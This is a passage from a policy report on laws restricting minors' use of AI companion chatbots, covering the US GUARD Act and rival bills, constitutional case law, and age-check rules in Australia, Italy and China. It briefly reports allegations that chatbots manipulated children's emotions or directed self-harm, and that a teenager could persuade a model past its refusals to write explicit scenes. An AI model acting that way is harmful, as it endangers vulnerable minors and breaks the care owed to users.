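| Asks once how the student is feeling | Uncertain |
| Asks about her worries every evening and tells her it missed her | Very probably |
| Plays Abraham Lincoln for one history lesson | Probably not |
| Plays the same fictional boyfriend for months | Yes |

The definition applies to the chatbot as a whole, not to a single conversation. If the exchange with the student makes the assistant a companion, the operator must exclude minors and check the age of every user, including those who only want help with chemistry.

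The original definition covered only chatbots "designed to encourage or facilitate" simulated relationships, so the maker of a homework assistant could have argued that its product was not designed for that purpose. The committee dropped this condition. The new wording requires persistence in some cases, which narrows the definition, but it puts general assistants at greater risk because their behaviour now counts regardless of their purpose.

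An operator could reduce the risk by having its assistant avoid emotional subjects. But a teenager's message about wanting to die is also an emotional disclosure, and the bill has no exception for a reply that tells them where to get help. Congress could fix this by exempting crisis referrals and brief expressions of concern.

### The sponsors' case

Hawley presents the bill as a limited response to an emergency. After sharing accounts from families at the committee meeting, he said, "No amount of profit justifies the destruction of our families and our children." *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), published by his office, refers to children who died or harmed themselves "at the direction of AI chatbots". Families have alleged that chatbots directed these acts, but neither the settled Garcia case nor the pending Raine case has established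 it.

The sponsors also argue that companion chatbots exploit children's immaturity by manipulating their emotions. A parent may reasonably object to a product that tells a lonely 13-year-old it loves them, even if nothing worse happens, so this argument doesn't require proof that a chatbot caused a particular death.

Duball reports in *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate* that Hawley called the bill "targeted, tailored" and "very modest", and said the sponsors could have gone much further. He stressed that companies could still offer minors chatbots for learning and leisure. Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat and cosponsor, argued that AI is developing faster than social media did, which leaves Congress less time to act. Representative Blake Moore, who is leading the House version with Representative Valerie Foushee, expects it to encourage minors to spend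 time with people in person.

Moore's prediction is uncertain because minors who lose access to one companion chatbot may find another. A federal law would at least cover every company operating in the United States, though.

### Parents, anonymity and lost benefits

In *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions*, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) objects that the bill leaves parents no choice, because they could not consent to their child's use or register an account for the child. ITIF also argues that one rule for all minors ignores differences in maturity, even between two 16-year-olds.

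The bill regulates companies rather than families, so a parent could still get around the ban by lending a child a verified adult account. This would be the only way for a parent to make an exception, and one of the least safe, because the child would be using the adult version of the chatbot.

ITIF calls the bill a ban on minors "to keep them off chatbots entirely". That exaggerates the bill's reach if courts read its definition narrowly, though some operators might exclude minors from general assistants as a precaution. The digital rights group EFF, which opposes the bill, predicts that companies facing large penalties "won't parse small distinctions", according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. Critics worry that minors could lose access to homework help and even customer service chatbots. The bill exempts chatbots that cannot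 answer questions outside a narrow purpose. The exemption should cover some customer service tools but few homework assistants built on general models.

EFF's prediction is easier to judge with some invented numbers. Suppose an operator has 100,000 minors as users and sees a 5% chance that a court will treat its assistant as a companion. If each minor counts as one violation, the maximum penalty is $25 billion. Even if a court imposed only 1% of that, the expected penalty would be

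0.05 × 0.01 × $25 billion = $12.5 million,

or $125 for each minor. An operator that earned less than this from a typical teenager would have a financial reason to shut teenagers out. The bill doesn't specify how to count violations, which makes the risk harder to estimate.

Age checks also affect adults. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Medill that age verification "becomes a form of identity verification", which could deter someone from discussing politics or asking about a sensitive medical problem. Cato takes no position on the bill. Huddleston described checks for every chatbot, so her objection applies less to the committee's version, unless general assistants also count as companions.

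Senator Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, voted for the bill but raised similar concerns about privacy and security, and called the age checks an area to "fine tune". The bill limits the data that operators collect and keep, requires encryption and bans selling the data. These rules would make a theft like the one at Discord less damaging, but the company that checks a user's document would still know who they are. Cryptographic proofs of age could come much closer to anonymity, and the bill's open-ended list of methods seems to allow them.

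Some objections concern what minors would lose. Right after voting for the bill, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, asked for changes to its ban, citing the "extraordinary results" of a Texas school that teaches with AI. Aden Hizkias of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, warned that a generation without access would not learn to use the tools. Both arguments are stronger against barring minors from general assistants than against barring them from companions. ITIF argues that companions can also help minors, by acting as tutors, coaches or therapists and by letting them practise social skills with less pressure. The evidence for these benefits is still mainly users' own reports.

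### Rival bills

Other senators want to give parents more control instead of banning companions. The Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved a package of bills on August 5 (Birnbaum, 2026, *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*). The package would require AI companies to add privacy safeguards for children and create "family accounts" that let parents manage a child's use of chatbots.

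Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced the SAFE KIDS Act in June to address children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). A July bill from Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted would require parental safeguards and bar chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

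Family accounts would preserve the choice that ITIF wants, but like ChatGPT's parental controls, they would do nothing for a teenager who has no parent willing to use them. The GUARD Act would protect that teenager from AI companions if the age check worked.

None of these bills is likely to pass easily. The House passed its own children's online safety package on June 29, but its future is unclear because of differences with the Senate, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). The House version lacks the Senate's requirement that technology companies take reasonable care to prevent harm to minors. Several senators have called the House version "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

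### What the Supreme Court allowed in 2025

The First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies, so Character.AI was free to ban minors from its chats even though a federal law requiring such a ban might be unconstitutional.

US courts review some laws that restrict speech more strictly than others. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that a law serves a compelling interest and restricts as little speech as possible. Few laws pass this test. Intermediate scrutiny, which is easier to satisfy, requires that a law advance an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

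In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, decided in June 2025, the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a Texas law that requires a website to verify users' ages if more than a third of its material is sexual and harmful to minors. The majority started from an old rule that states may keep such material from minors, who have no constitutional right to it. It reasoned that the power to exclude minors includes the power to check ages, and that adults have no right to avoid the check. It therefore considered the burden on adults incidental and applied intermediate scrutiny. The three dissenters wanted strict scrutiny because the law made it harder for adults to reach speech they have a constitutional right to see.

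This reasoning doesn't easily extend to ordinary conversation, because minors have a right to most speech that isn't sexual. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors and refused to create a new category of speech that states could keep from children. A chatbot's words of comfort to a student after an exam are much closer to the speech protected in that case than to pornography.

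The GUARD Act's offence concerning sexual material is therefore more likely to survive a constitutional challenge than its ban on companions. The ban would apply even if a companion never discussed sex, and a court would have to examine the chatbot's words for affection or emotional disclosures to decide whether it was a companion. That is a strong reason to treat the ban as a restriction on the content of speech, to which courts normally apply strict scrutiny.

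*Brown* also shows how hard strict scrutiny would be to satisfy. California had studies linking violent games to aggression, but the Court wanted evidence that the games caused harm. The evidence on companions is no better so far. The government would still need evidence of causation even though the GUARD Act's findings call protecting children from companions "a compelling governmental interest".

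Opponents could cite the rival bills to argue that family accounts would restrict less speech than the GUARD Act. The government could answer that an alternative must be effective, and point to ChatGPT's missed parental alerts and the families that never link accounts. Evidence about how well parental controls work would therefore matter in court as well as in Congress.

### Whether a chatbot's replies are speech

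The government might avoid strict scrutiny by arguing that a chatbot's replies aren't protected speech. In Garcia's case, the judge was not prepared to hold that they were, but let Character Technologies invoke its users' right to receive speech. The parties settled before an appeals court could review either decision.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute told Medill that chatbots have a "diluted" First Amendment interest, and he thinks the government would have a strong chance of defeating a challenge by AI companies. One argument for this view is that no person chooses or reads a chatbot's sentences before the user sees them. But OpenAI's Model Spec resembles an editorial policy, and in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court treated social media companies' choices about what to display as protected expression.

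A ruling on social media feeds gives the government some help. In August 2026 a California judge refused to block SB 976, holding that personalised feeds for minors are a "mirror" of users' own interests and not free speech (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). The decision keeps SB 976 in force for now, and SB 1119 takes its age-check standard for chatbot websites from that law. But the mirror comparison fits chatbots less well, because a chatbot composes new sentences and may contradict the user, whereas a feed selects posts according to what the user has watched.

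The only 2026 decision covered here on a law about AI output concerns images. In September, a federal judge denied xAI's request to halt Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, citing the harm from spreading sexualised images (Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*). Such images can injure people who never used the software, which makes them easier to restrict than a private conversation with a companion chatbot, even if courts treat both as speech.

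Adults who discuss politics or an illness with a chatbot are exercising their own speech rights, and an identity check could discourage them even if the First Amendment didn't protect the chatbot's replies.

### How lower courts have treated age checks

No court appears to have ruled yet on an age-check law written for chatbots. The closest case concerns Texas's App Store Accountability Act, which requires app stores to check users' ages and get a parent's consent before minors download apps. In December 2025, Judge Robert Pitman blocked the Act, finding that it restricted the content of speech and probably violated the First Amendment, according to JURIST's *US federal court blocks Texas app store age verification law* (2025). He compared the Act to requiring "every bookstore to verify the age of every customer at the door" (*Judge blocks Texas app store age verification law*).

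The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, disagreed. On June 4, 2026, it found that Texas was likely to win and let the law stay in force during the appeal (Bloomberg Government, *Texas App Store Injunction Remains Blocked, Fifth Circuit Says*, 2026). The challengers then asked the Supreme Court to undo that order (*Appendix to Emergency Application for Vacatur*, 2026).

Even if the Texas law is ultimately upheld, courts might still strike down the GUARD Act. The Fifth Circuit's *Published Order* (2026) describes the Texas law as a way to help parents supervise their children's downloads, while the GUARD Act would overrule parents who wanted to let their child use an AI companion. However, the GUARD Act is narrower, because it would require age checks only for one kind of chatbot. Texas requires them for all apps, including Bible and weather apps.

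Rulings on social media laws point in different directions:

- In February, a court in Virginia blocked daily time limits for minors, according to DLA Piper's *Virginia’s social media time-limit law for minors blocked* (2026).
- A judge blocked Arkansas's law on age checks and addictive features, finding most of the free-speech challenges likely to succeed "even under intermediate scrutiny" (Biometric Update's *NetChoice wins in Arkansas but faces forever war against age assurance*).
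- In Nebraska, Judge John Gerrard's *Memorandum and Order* (2026) blocked age checks for people opening accounts. MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026) reports that Gerrard also blocked a parental-consent rule but allowed a requirement for a dashboard through which parents can monitor a child's messages.
- In June, the Sixth Circuit upheld Ohio's law restricting minors' use of social media. Masnick and Gellis, in *netchoice*, a collection of posts on the blog Techdirt, criticise the decision as a sign that *Paxton* is spreading beyond pornography.

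The Arkansas ruling suggests that an age check can fail even if courts extend *Paxton*'s easier test to ordinary speech. The Nebraska ruling suggests that tools for parents are more likely to survive a court challenge than compulsory age checks. The Virginia ruling could threaten California's default limit of two hours a day with companion chatbots, though a court might treat conversations with software differently from conversations with people.

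Most of these rulings are preliminary decisions about who is likely to win, and district court rulings don't bind other judges. Challengers to a federal law could also sue where earlier rulings favour them. If appeals courts continued to disagree, the Supreme Court would probably have to decide how broadly *Paxton* applies.

A court could also strike down part of the GUARD Act and keep the rest, because the committee added a clause that allows this. If a court struck down the ban on companions, the Act's disclosure requirements and criminal offences might survive. The Ninth Circuit took a similarly selective approach in March, when it narrowed an order that had blocked all of California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, a law on online services that children are likely to use (Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026)).

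### Could federal action override the state laws?

The GUARD Act would not override, or pre-empt, most state laws, because it preserves any that are "at least as protective" of chatbot users. ITIF complains that this would do nothing about the patchwork of state rules. Ambrose counts nearly 100 state chatbot safety bills introduced so far.

It is debatable whether California's SB 1119 is at least as protective as the GUARD Act. It lets minors use companions, which the GUARD Act would forbid, but it sets limits on time and memory that the federal bill lacks. An operator could comply with both by barring minors from anything the federal law defines as a companion and applying California's limits to its other chatbots. A court would therefore have little reason to strike down the state law for conflicting with the federal one.

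President Trump has pushed for much broader pre-emption of state AI laws. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so Trump's order of December 11, 2025 works indirectly. In it, he told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws the administration considers onerous, and asked officials to draft a federal law overriding state AI rules.

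The order said the draft law must not override otherwise lawful state protections for child safety. That exception doesn't apply to the task force, so the administration could still challenge a state's chatbot law in court. The exception's scope is also unclear. New York's S9051B, for example, is a child-safety law, but it restricts chatbots for every adult in the state who hasn't passed an age check.

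In June 2026, the White House offered to support federal online safety laws in return for blocking state AI laws. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) lists federal age verification and the Kids Online Safety Act among the proposed concessions, and reports that free speech groups objected. Such a deal could leave children less protected from chatbots if Congress replaced detailed state rules with laws written mainly for social media.

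A September draft from Senate negotiators would also override state AI laws. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A narrower House draft would stop states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). New York's feature bans would probably survive the House draft because they regulate how a finished chatbot interacts with users. California's requirement to assess risks before releasing a chatbot would be easier to challenge, though the state's limits on time, memory and romance should be as safe as New York's bans.

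## Rules outside the United States: Australia, Italy and China

US courts are still deciding when a government may require age checks for ordinary speech. Regulators in Australia, Italy and China have already demanded such checks from chatbot companies. Australia restricts what chatbots can show minors, Italy's data protection authority has relied on privacy law, and China has written rules specifically for AI companions.

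### Australia's industry codes

In Australia, industry groups draft codes of practice for online safety, which become enforceable once eSafety, the national regulator, registers them. In September 2025, eSafety registered codes that cover chatbots. Its *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide* argues that codes written by industry show what companies consider feasible.

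The codes cover material that Australia's classification scheme reserves for adults. eSafety's *Age restricted Material Codes fact sheet* (2026) explains that the codes focus on images and videos but also cover AI-generated material and companion chatbots. *Australia turns its AI crackdown on the gatekeepers* (2026) lists pornography, extreme violence and self-harm among the subjects, and names ChatGPT among the affected services.

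Most of the duties began on March 9, 2026. According to eSafety's *Frequently asked questions about access to online porn and other adult content*, search engines had until June 27 to introduce age checks for logged-in users, and app stores had until September 9 to introduce them for people downloading adult-rated apps.

The operator of a companion chatbot can comply either by preventing the chatbot from generating the restricted material for anyone, or by checking ages and offering the material only to adults. In both cases, the operator must also provide crisis and mental health information.

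An operator that blocks the material for everyone doesn't need to check users' faces or passports. But the model's refusals are then the only safeguard, so nothing else stops a 13-year-old who persuades the model to write an explicit scene. OpenAI would have needed age checks for the erotic mode it shelved. eSafety's *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online* says such checks must be "accurate, robust, fair and reliable". The error rates reported for ChatGPT's age prediction in March 2026 would have made that standard hard to meet.

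A company that disobeys a direction to comply with the codes risks a civil penalty of up to A$49.5 million. Because the penalty requires a prior direction, a company may get a chance to fix a failure before it is penalized.

### Notices to four companion services

In October 2025, before the codes took effect, eSafety sent notices to four companion services asking how they protected children. None had meaningful age checks. They relied mainly on self-declaration or app store age ratings. The table shows the other gaps eSafety found and what each company did afterwards.

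| Service | Other gaps | Response in Australia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Character.AI | None listed | Introduced age checks in early 2026 and removed chat for under-18s |
| Chai | No crisis referrals, no output checks on some models, and no reports of child abuse material to the authorities | Ended free chats with companions and now requires a subscription |
| Nomi | No crisis referrals, no safety staff or moderators, and some models not monitored or tested for weaknesses | Promised further age checks |
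| Chub AI | No crisis referrals, no safety staff or moderators, and some models not monitored or tested for weaknesses | Blocked Australian users |

eSafety considers the improved age checks and Chub AI's withdrawal positive developments. The withdrawal also shut out Australian adults, and anyone can get around a block based on location with a VPN, as many people did in Britain in 2025. Chai's subscription will probably deter some children, but it doesn't distinguish an adult from a 15-year-old who has a parent's card.

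These findings come from the companies' own answers. An admission that a service has no moderators is believable because a company has little reason to invent it, but a favourable answer needs checking. In November 2026, Julie Inman Grant, the eSafety Commissioner, similarly called for regulators to have stronger powers to examine AI systems independently, because company assurances can't establish whether safeguards work (Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms*).

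eSafety also surveyed 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17. It found that 79% had used an AI assistant or companion, but only 8% had used a companion, which it estimates is about 200,000 children nationally. By the same arithmetic, nearly 2 million had used some kind of chatbot. Rules that covered only companion apps would therefore miss most young users, and Inman Grant warns that assistants are acquiring some of the same features.

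Small foreign companies may ignore an Australian penalty. eSafety has said it could also take action involving the search engines and app stores through which people find their services. Removing an app from a store would seriously harm a service that people use on their phones. A website removed from search results would be less affected, since anyone who knows the address can still visit it.

Another limitation of the codes is that a chatbot can play a 14-year-old's devoted girlfriend without producing any adult-rated material. Australian legislators have started to address this. Parliament passed a Digital Duty of Care law on November 25, 2026, according to Children of the Digital Age's *Australia Makes Technology Companies Responsible for Preventing Online Harm* (2026). The lower house had amended the bill, with the government's support, to require online services to protect children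 from chatbots designed to simulate emotional intimacy and encourage dependence in place of human relationships. Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* reports that the amendment doesn't prohibit children from using chatbots. It is therefore closer to New York's feature ban than to the GUARD Act.

### Italy's case against Replika

Italy acted nearly three years before eSafety sent its notices, and without a law on chatbots. Its data protection authority, the Garante, used the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. On February 2, 2023, the Garante ordered Luka, the US company behind the companion app Replika, to stop processing the data of people in Italy. In response, Luka blocked access to Replika from Italy.

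At the time, Replika asked new users for their name, email address and gender, but not their age. It didn't block users who said they were underage, even though Luka said the app was only for adults.

The Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) found that this broke the GDPR, which limits a company to the personal data it needs for its stated purpose and requires it to build suitable protections into the service. An adults-only service doesn't need children's data, so by failing to keep children out, Luka collected more than it was allowed to. The Garante also held that the lack of a common European standard for age checks didn't excuse having no checks.

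Under this reasoning, a company's ban on minors can count against it if the company doesn't enforce the ban. But a company may have to collect more data about every adult to avoid collecting any about children.

In June 2023 the Garante agreed to lift the block if Luka made several changes. These included asking users for a birth date, making rejected users wait before entering a different one, and planning a way to keep minors out, possibly with software that analysed users' language. Luka set the wait at 24 hours. It also told the Garante that it had restricted sexual conversations to people who were already users on February 1, 2023, which excluded adults who joined later.

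The Garante tested Replika's new age checks before its 2025 decision and found they were easy to get past. A child could sign up with a false birth date, then change it to the real one and keep access. Someone who failed the check in a private browser window could try again immediately with another email address. When users said they were under 18, Replika only asked them to confirm that they were over 18.

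The Garante gave Luka 30 days to fix these flaws and fined it €5 million for the original violations, which also included an inadequate privacy policy. An appeal is pending, according to Garante's *AI*, the press release on the fine.

### The annulled ChatGPT fine

The action against ChatGPT began in a similar way. On March 30, 2023, after a data breach, the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It suspended the ban twelve days later and ordered OpenAI to make changes, including a public information campaign. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million.

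Missing age checks were only one of five charges. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* emphasised another, which was training ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis. The size of the fine is therefore a poor guide to the penalty for missing age checks alone.

On March 18, 2026, a court in Rome annulled the whole decision because the Garante no longer had the authority to make it. Under the GDPR, a company with an establishment in the EU normally answers to the data protection authority of that country for processing that affects several member states. Tribunale di Roma (2026) sets out the sequence:

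- OpenAI created an Irish subsidiary on March 24, 2023.
- The Garante opened penalty proceedings on January 26, 2024.
- The Irish authority recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment on February 15, 2024.
- The Garante imposed the fine on November 2, 2024.

The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before the recognition. The court disagreed, holding that any case without a final decision should have moved to Ireland.

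The court never considered whether OpenAI should have checked ages. The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), expects the Irish authority to take up the charges. It adds that national authorities can still order provisional measures in urgent cases, so another temporary block in Italy is still possible.

The Rome ruling may not help Luka. The company claimed to have an establishment in the Netherlands, but the Garante found no evidence of one, and if a company has none in the EU, each national authority can act in its own territory. The ruling still gives companies a reason to open a European office quickly, because this can move a pending case to a different regulator.

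Persona's check is stricter for ChatGPT users in Italy, who may need both a selfie and a document. OpenAI's help page still listed this rule seven months after the court overturned the fine. OpenAI doesn't give a reason for the rule, but the Garante's demands are a plausible explanation. Requiring both makes it much harder for a 17-year-old to pass by looking older, but a 50-year-old whose face would be enough elsewhere may also have to send Persona a passport.

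### China's rules for human-like AI

China's rules took effect on July 15, 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued them with four other government bodies. *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), by the state news agency Xinhua, links the rules to concern about emotional dependence. It cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors in which over 20% said they wanted to chat only with AI, not real people. The survey doesn't show whether AI caused that preference.

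The regulator had published a draft in December 2025, and the final version is narrower in two important ways.

| Subject | Draft | Final text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Services covered | Human-like AI that interacts with people emotionally | Human-like AI that provides continuous emotional interaction |
| Guardian's consent | Needed for all minors | Needed for children under 14 |
| Guardian or emergency contact at registration | Required from minors | Required from users generally |

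The definition in China's draft rules, 国家互联网信息办公室's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)* (2025), could have applied to an assistant that sympathised with a user only once. Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out that the draft's effect would depend on whether it covered only companions or virtually all chatbots. The final text requires continuous interaction and exempts tools for customer service, question answering, work, education and research that don't provide such interaction.

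Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* observed that the draft's consent rule, which Mayer Brown (2026) summarised, might have required a company handling a 16-year-old's data to get consent from both the teenager and a guardian. The final rules set the age at 14, which matches the limit in China's privacy law.

China's final rules bar operators from offering virtual partners or virtual relatives to anyone under 18, even if a parent agrees, according to *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa. A 15-year-old can still use a companion that plays some other role.

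Operators must take effective measures to identify minors and must normally switch their accounts to a special mode. They must also let users appeal. The mode must offer time limits and regular reminders of real life, and let guardians receive safety alerts, see an overview of the child's use, block particular characters and limit spending.

The rules require a reminder after every two hours of continuous use, for adults as well as minors, but they don't set a time limit. California's default limit is two hours a day.

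The crisis rule is stricter. If a user shows clear signs of a life-threatening situation, such as attempting suicide, the operator must intervene and promptly contact the guardian or emergency contact. California would let the operator connect the child to a hotline instead. China's registration rule gives the operator someone to contact even if no parent has linked an account. But the text doesn't require operators to verify the contact, so a teenager could enter a friend's number. It also doesn't expressly exempt cases in which telling a guardian would endanger the child.

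### What Chinese companies did

Several large companies removed companion features instead of adapting them. Tencent withdrew its companion service from the chatbot Yuanbao on June 30, and Alibaba closed Qianwen's on July 15. ByteDance discontinued the feature on Doubao the same day but gave users three months to move their data to its companion app, Maoxiang. Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* reports that several other chatbots then had an influx of users from Qianwen and Doubao. This influx is some evidence that people who lose a companion look for another, though presumably many of the users who moved were adults.

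Beijing Daily journalists tried several companion apps as the rules took effect. 北京日报's *“AI陪伴”新规落地，多平台未成年人使用权限进一步收紧* (2026) describes very uneven enforcement. EVE and MoMood required adults to prove their identity, in MoMood's case with a name, national identity number and emergency contact. On Zhumengdao, Maoxiang and Xingye, new users could start chatting without an immediate identity check.

When a reporter told a character on Maoxiang that they were 13, a warning about minors appeared, but the reporter could close it and continue. Replika's request for confirmation was just as easy to dismiss.

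The modes for minors were often very restrictive. Zhumengdao limited minors to 40 minutes a day, suggested a break every 15 minutes and capped spending at 200 yuan a month. It offered users aged 9 to 15 only a few characters and games, including a farming simulator and a game about life in the Tang dynasty. Xingye locked minors out from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. Maoxiang's mode displayed an English teacher and a physics tutor, but the reporter could not chat with either.

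Such a limited mode gives teenagers a strong reason to avoid being identified. Some were already discussing online how to use a parent's identity card, and one hoped there would be no face scan. The journalists' results cover only the first days, and operators may have tightened their checks since.

China's fines are small. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) gives a maximum of 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000, for a violation that endangers life or health and causes harm. If a thousand minors each spent up to Zhumengdao's monthly cap, one month's revenue from them would cover the maximum fine. Regulators can also suspend new registrations or close a service, which is a much greater threat to a large company.

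The same rules ban content that undermines state power or contradicts "socialist core values", so companies must police political speech as well as protect children. The information they collect to identify minors could make it riskier for adults to speak freely to a chatbot.

### What regulators can show about compliance

| | Australia | Italy | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal basis | Online safety codes | Data protection law | Administrative rules for companion services |
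| Whose age the operator must check | Users of chatbots that can produce restricted material, unless the operator blocks it for everyone | In Replika's case, all users of an adults-only service | Users of services that offer continuous emotional interaction |
| Main source of evidence | Companies' answers to notices | The Garante's tests of Replika | Operators' safety assessments and official inspections |
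| Largest penalty | A$49.5 million | €15 million imposed on OpenAI, later annulled | 200,000 yuan, or closure |

Italy's Garante has the most concrete evidence, because anyone could repeat its tests by changing a birth date or opening a private browser window. But it tested only one product, at one point in time. Australia's notices covered four companies and revealed failures that an outsider couldn't have seen, such as unmonitored models. However, the notices relied on the companies' own answers, and a company can describe a safeguard that doesn't work well.

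Of the three countries, China requires companies to give regulators the most information. Operators must submit a safety assessment when they launch a companion service, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment covers users' ages, the time they spend on the service and the protections for minors. Officials review the assessments every year and can inspect a company that fails to carry one out. The rules don't require anyone to publish the assessments, so parents and researchers may learn little from them.

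None of this evidence includes the share of minors that an age check misses. Without that figure, a regulator can show that a company has introduced a check, or that a particular trick defeats it, but not how many children the check keeps out.

### The United Kingdom, the European Union and Brazil

Other governments mostly apply broader laws that are already in force. The UK's Online Safety Act requires age checks for pornography, including pornography that a chatbot generates. It applies less clearly to companion chatbots, because Parliament wrote it mainly for search engines and for services where users see one another's posts. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit a person's age to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban could cover a manipulative companion chatbot, but it doesn't require age checks. Brazil's Digital Statute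 of the Child and Adolescent took effect in March 2026 and applies to digital services that minors are likely to use, which should include popular chatbots. Under the statute, services can't rely on users to declare their own age when controlling access to material that is unsuitable for minors.
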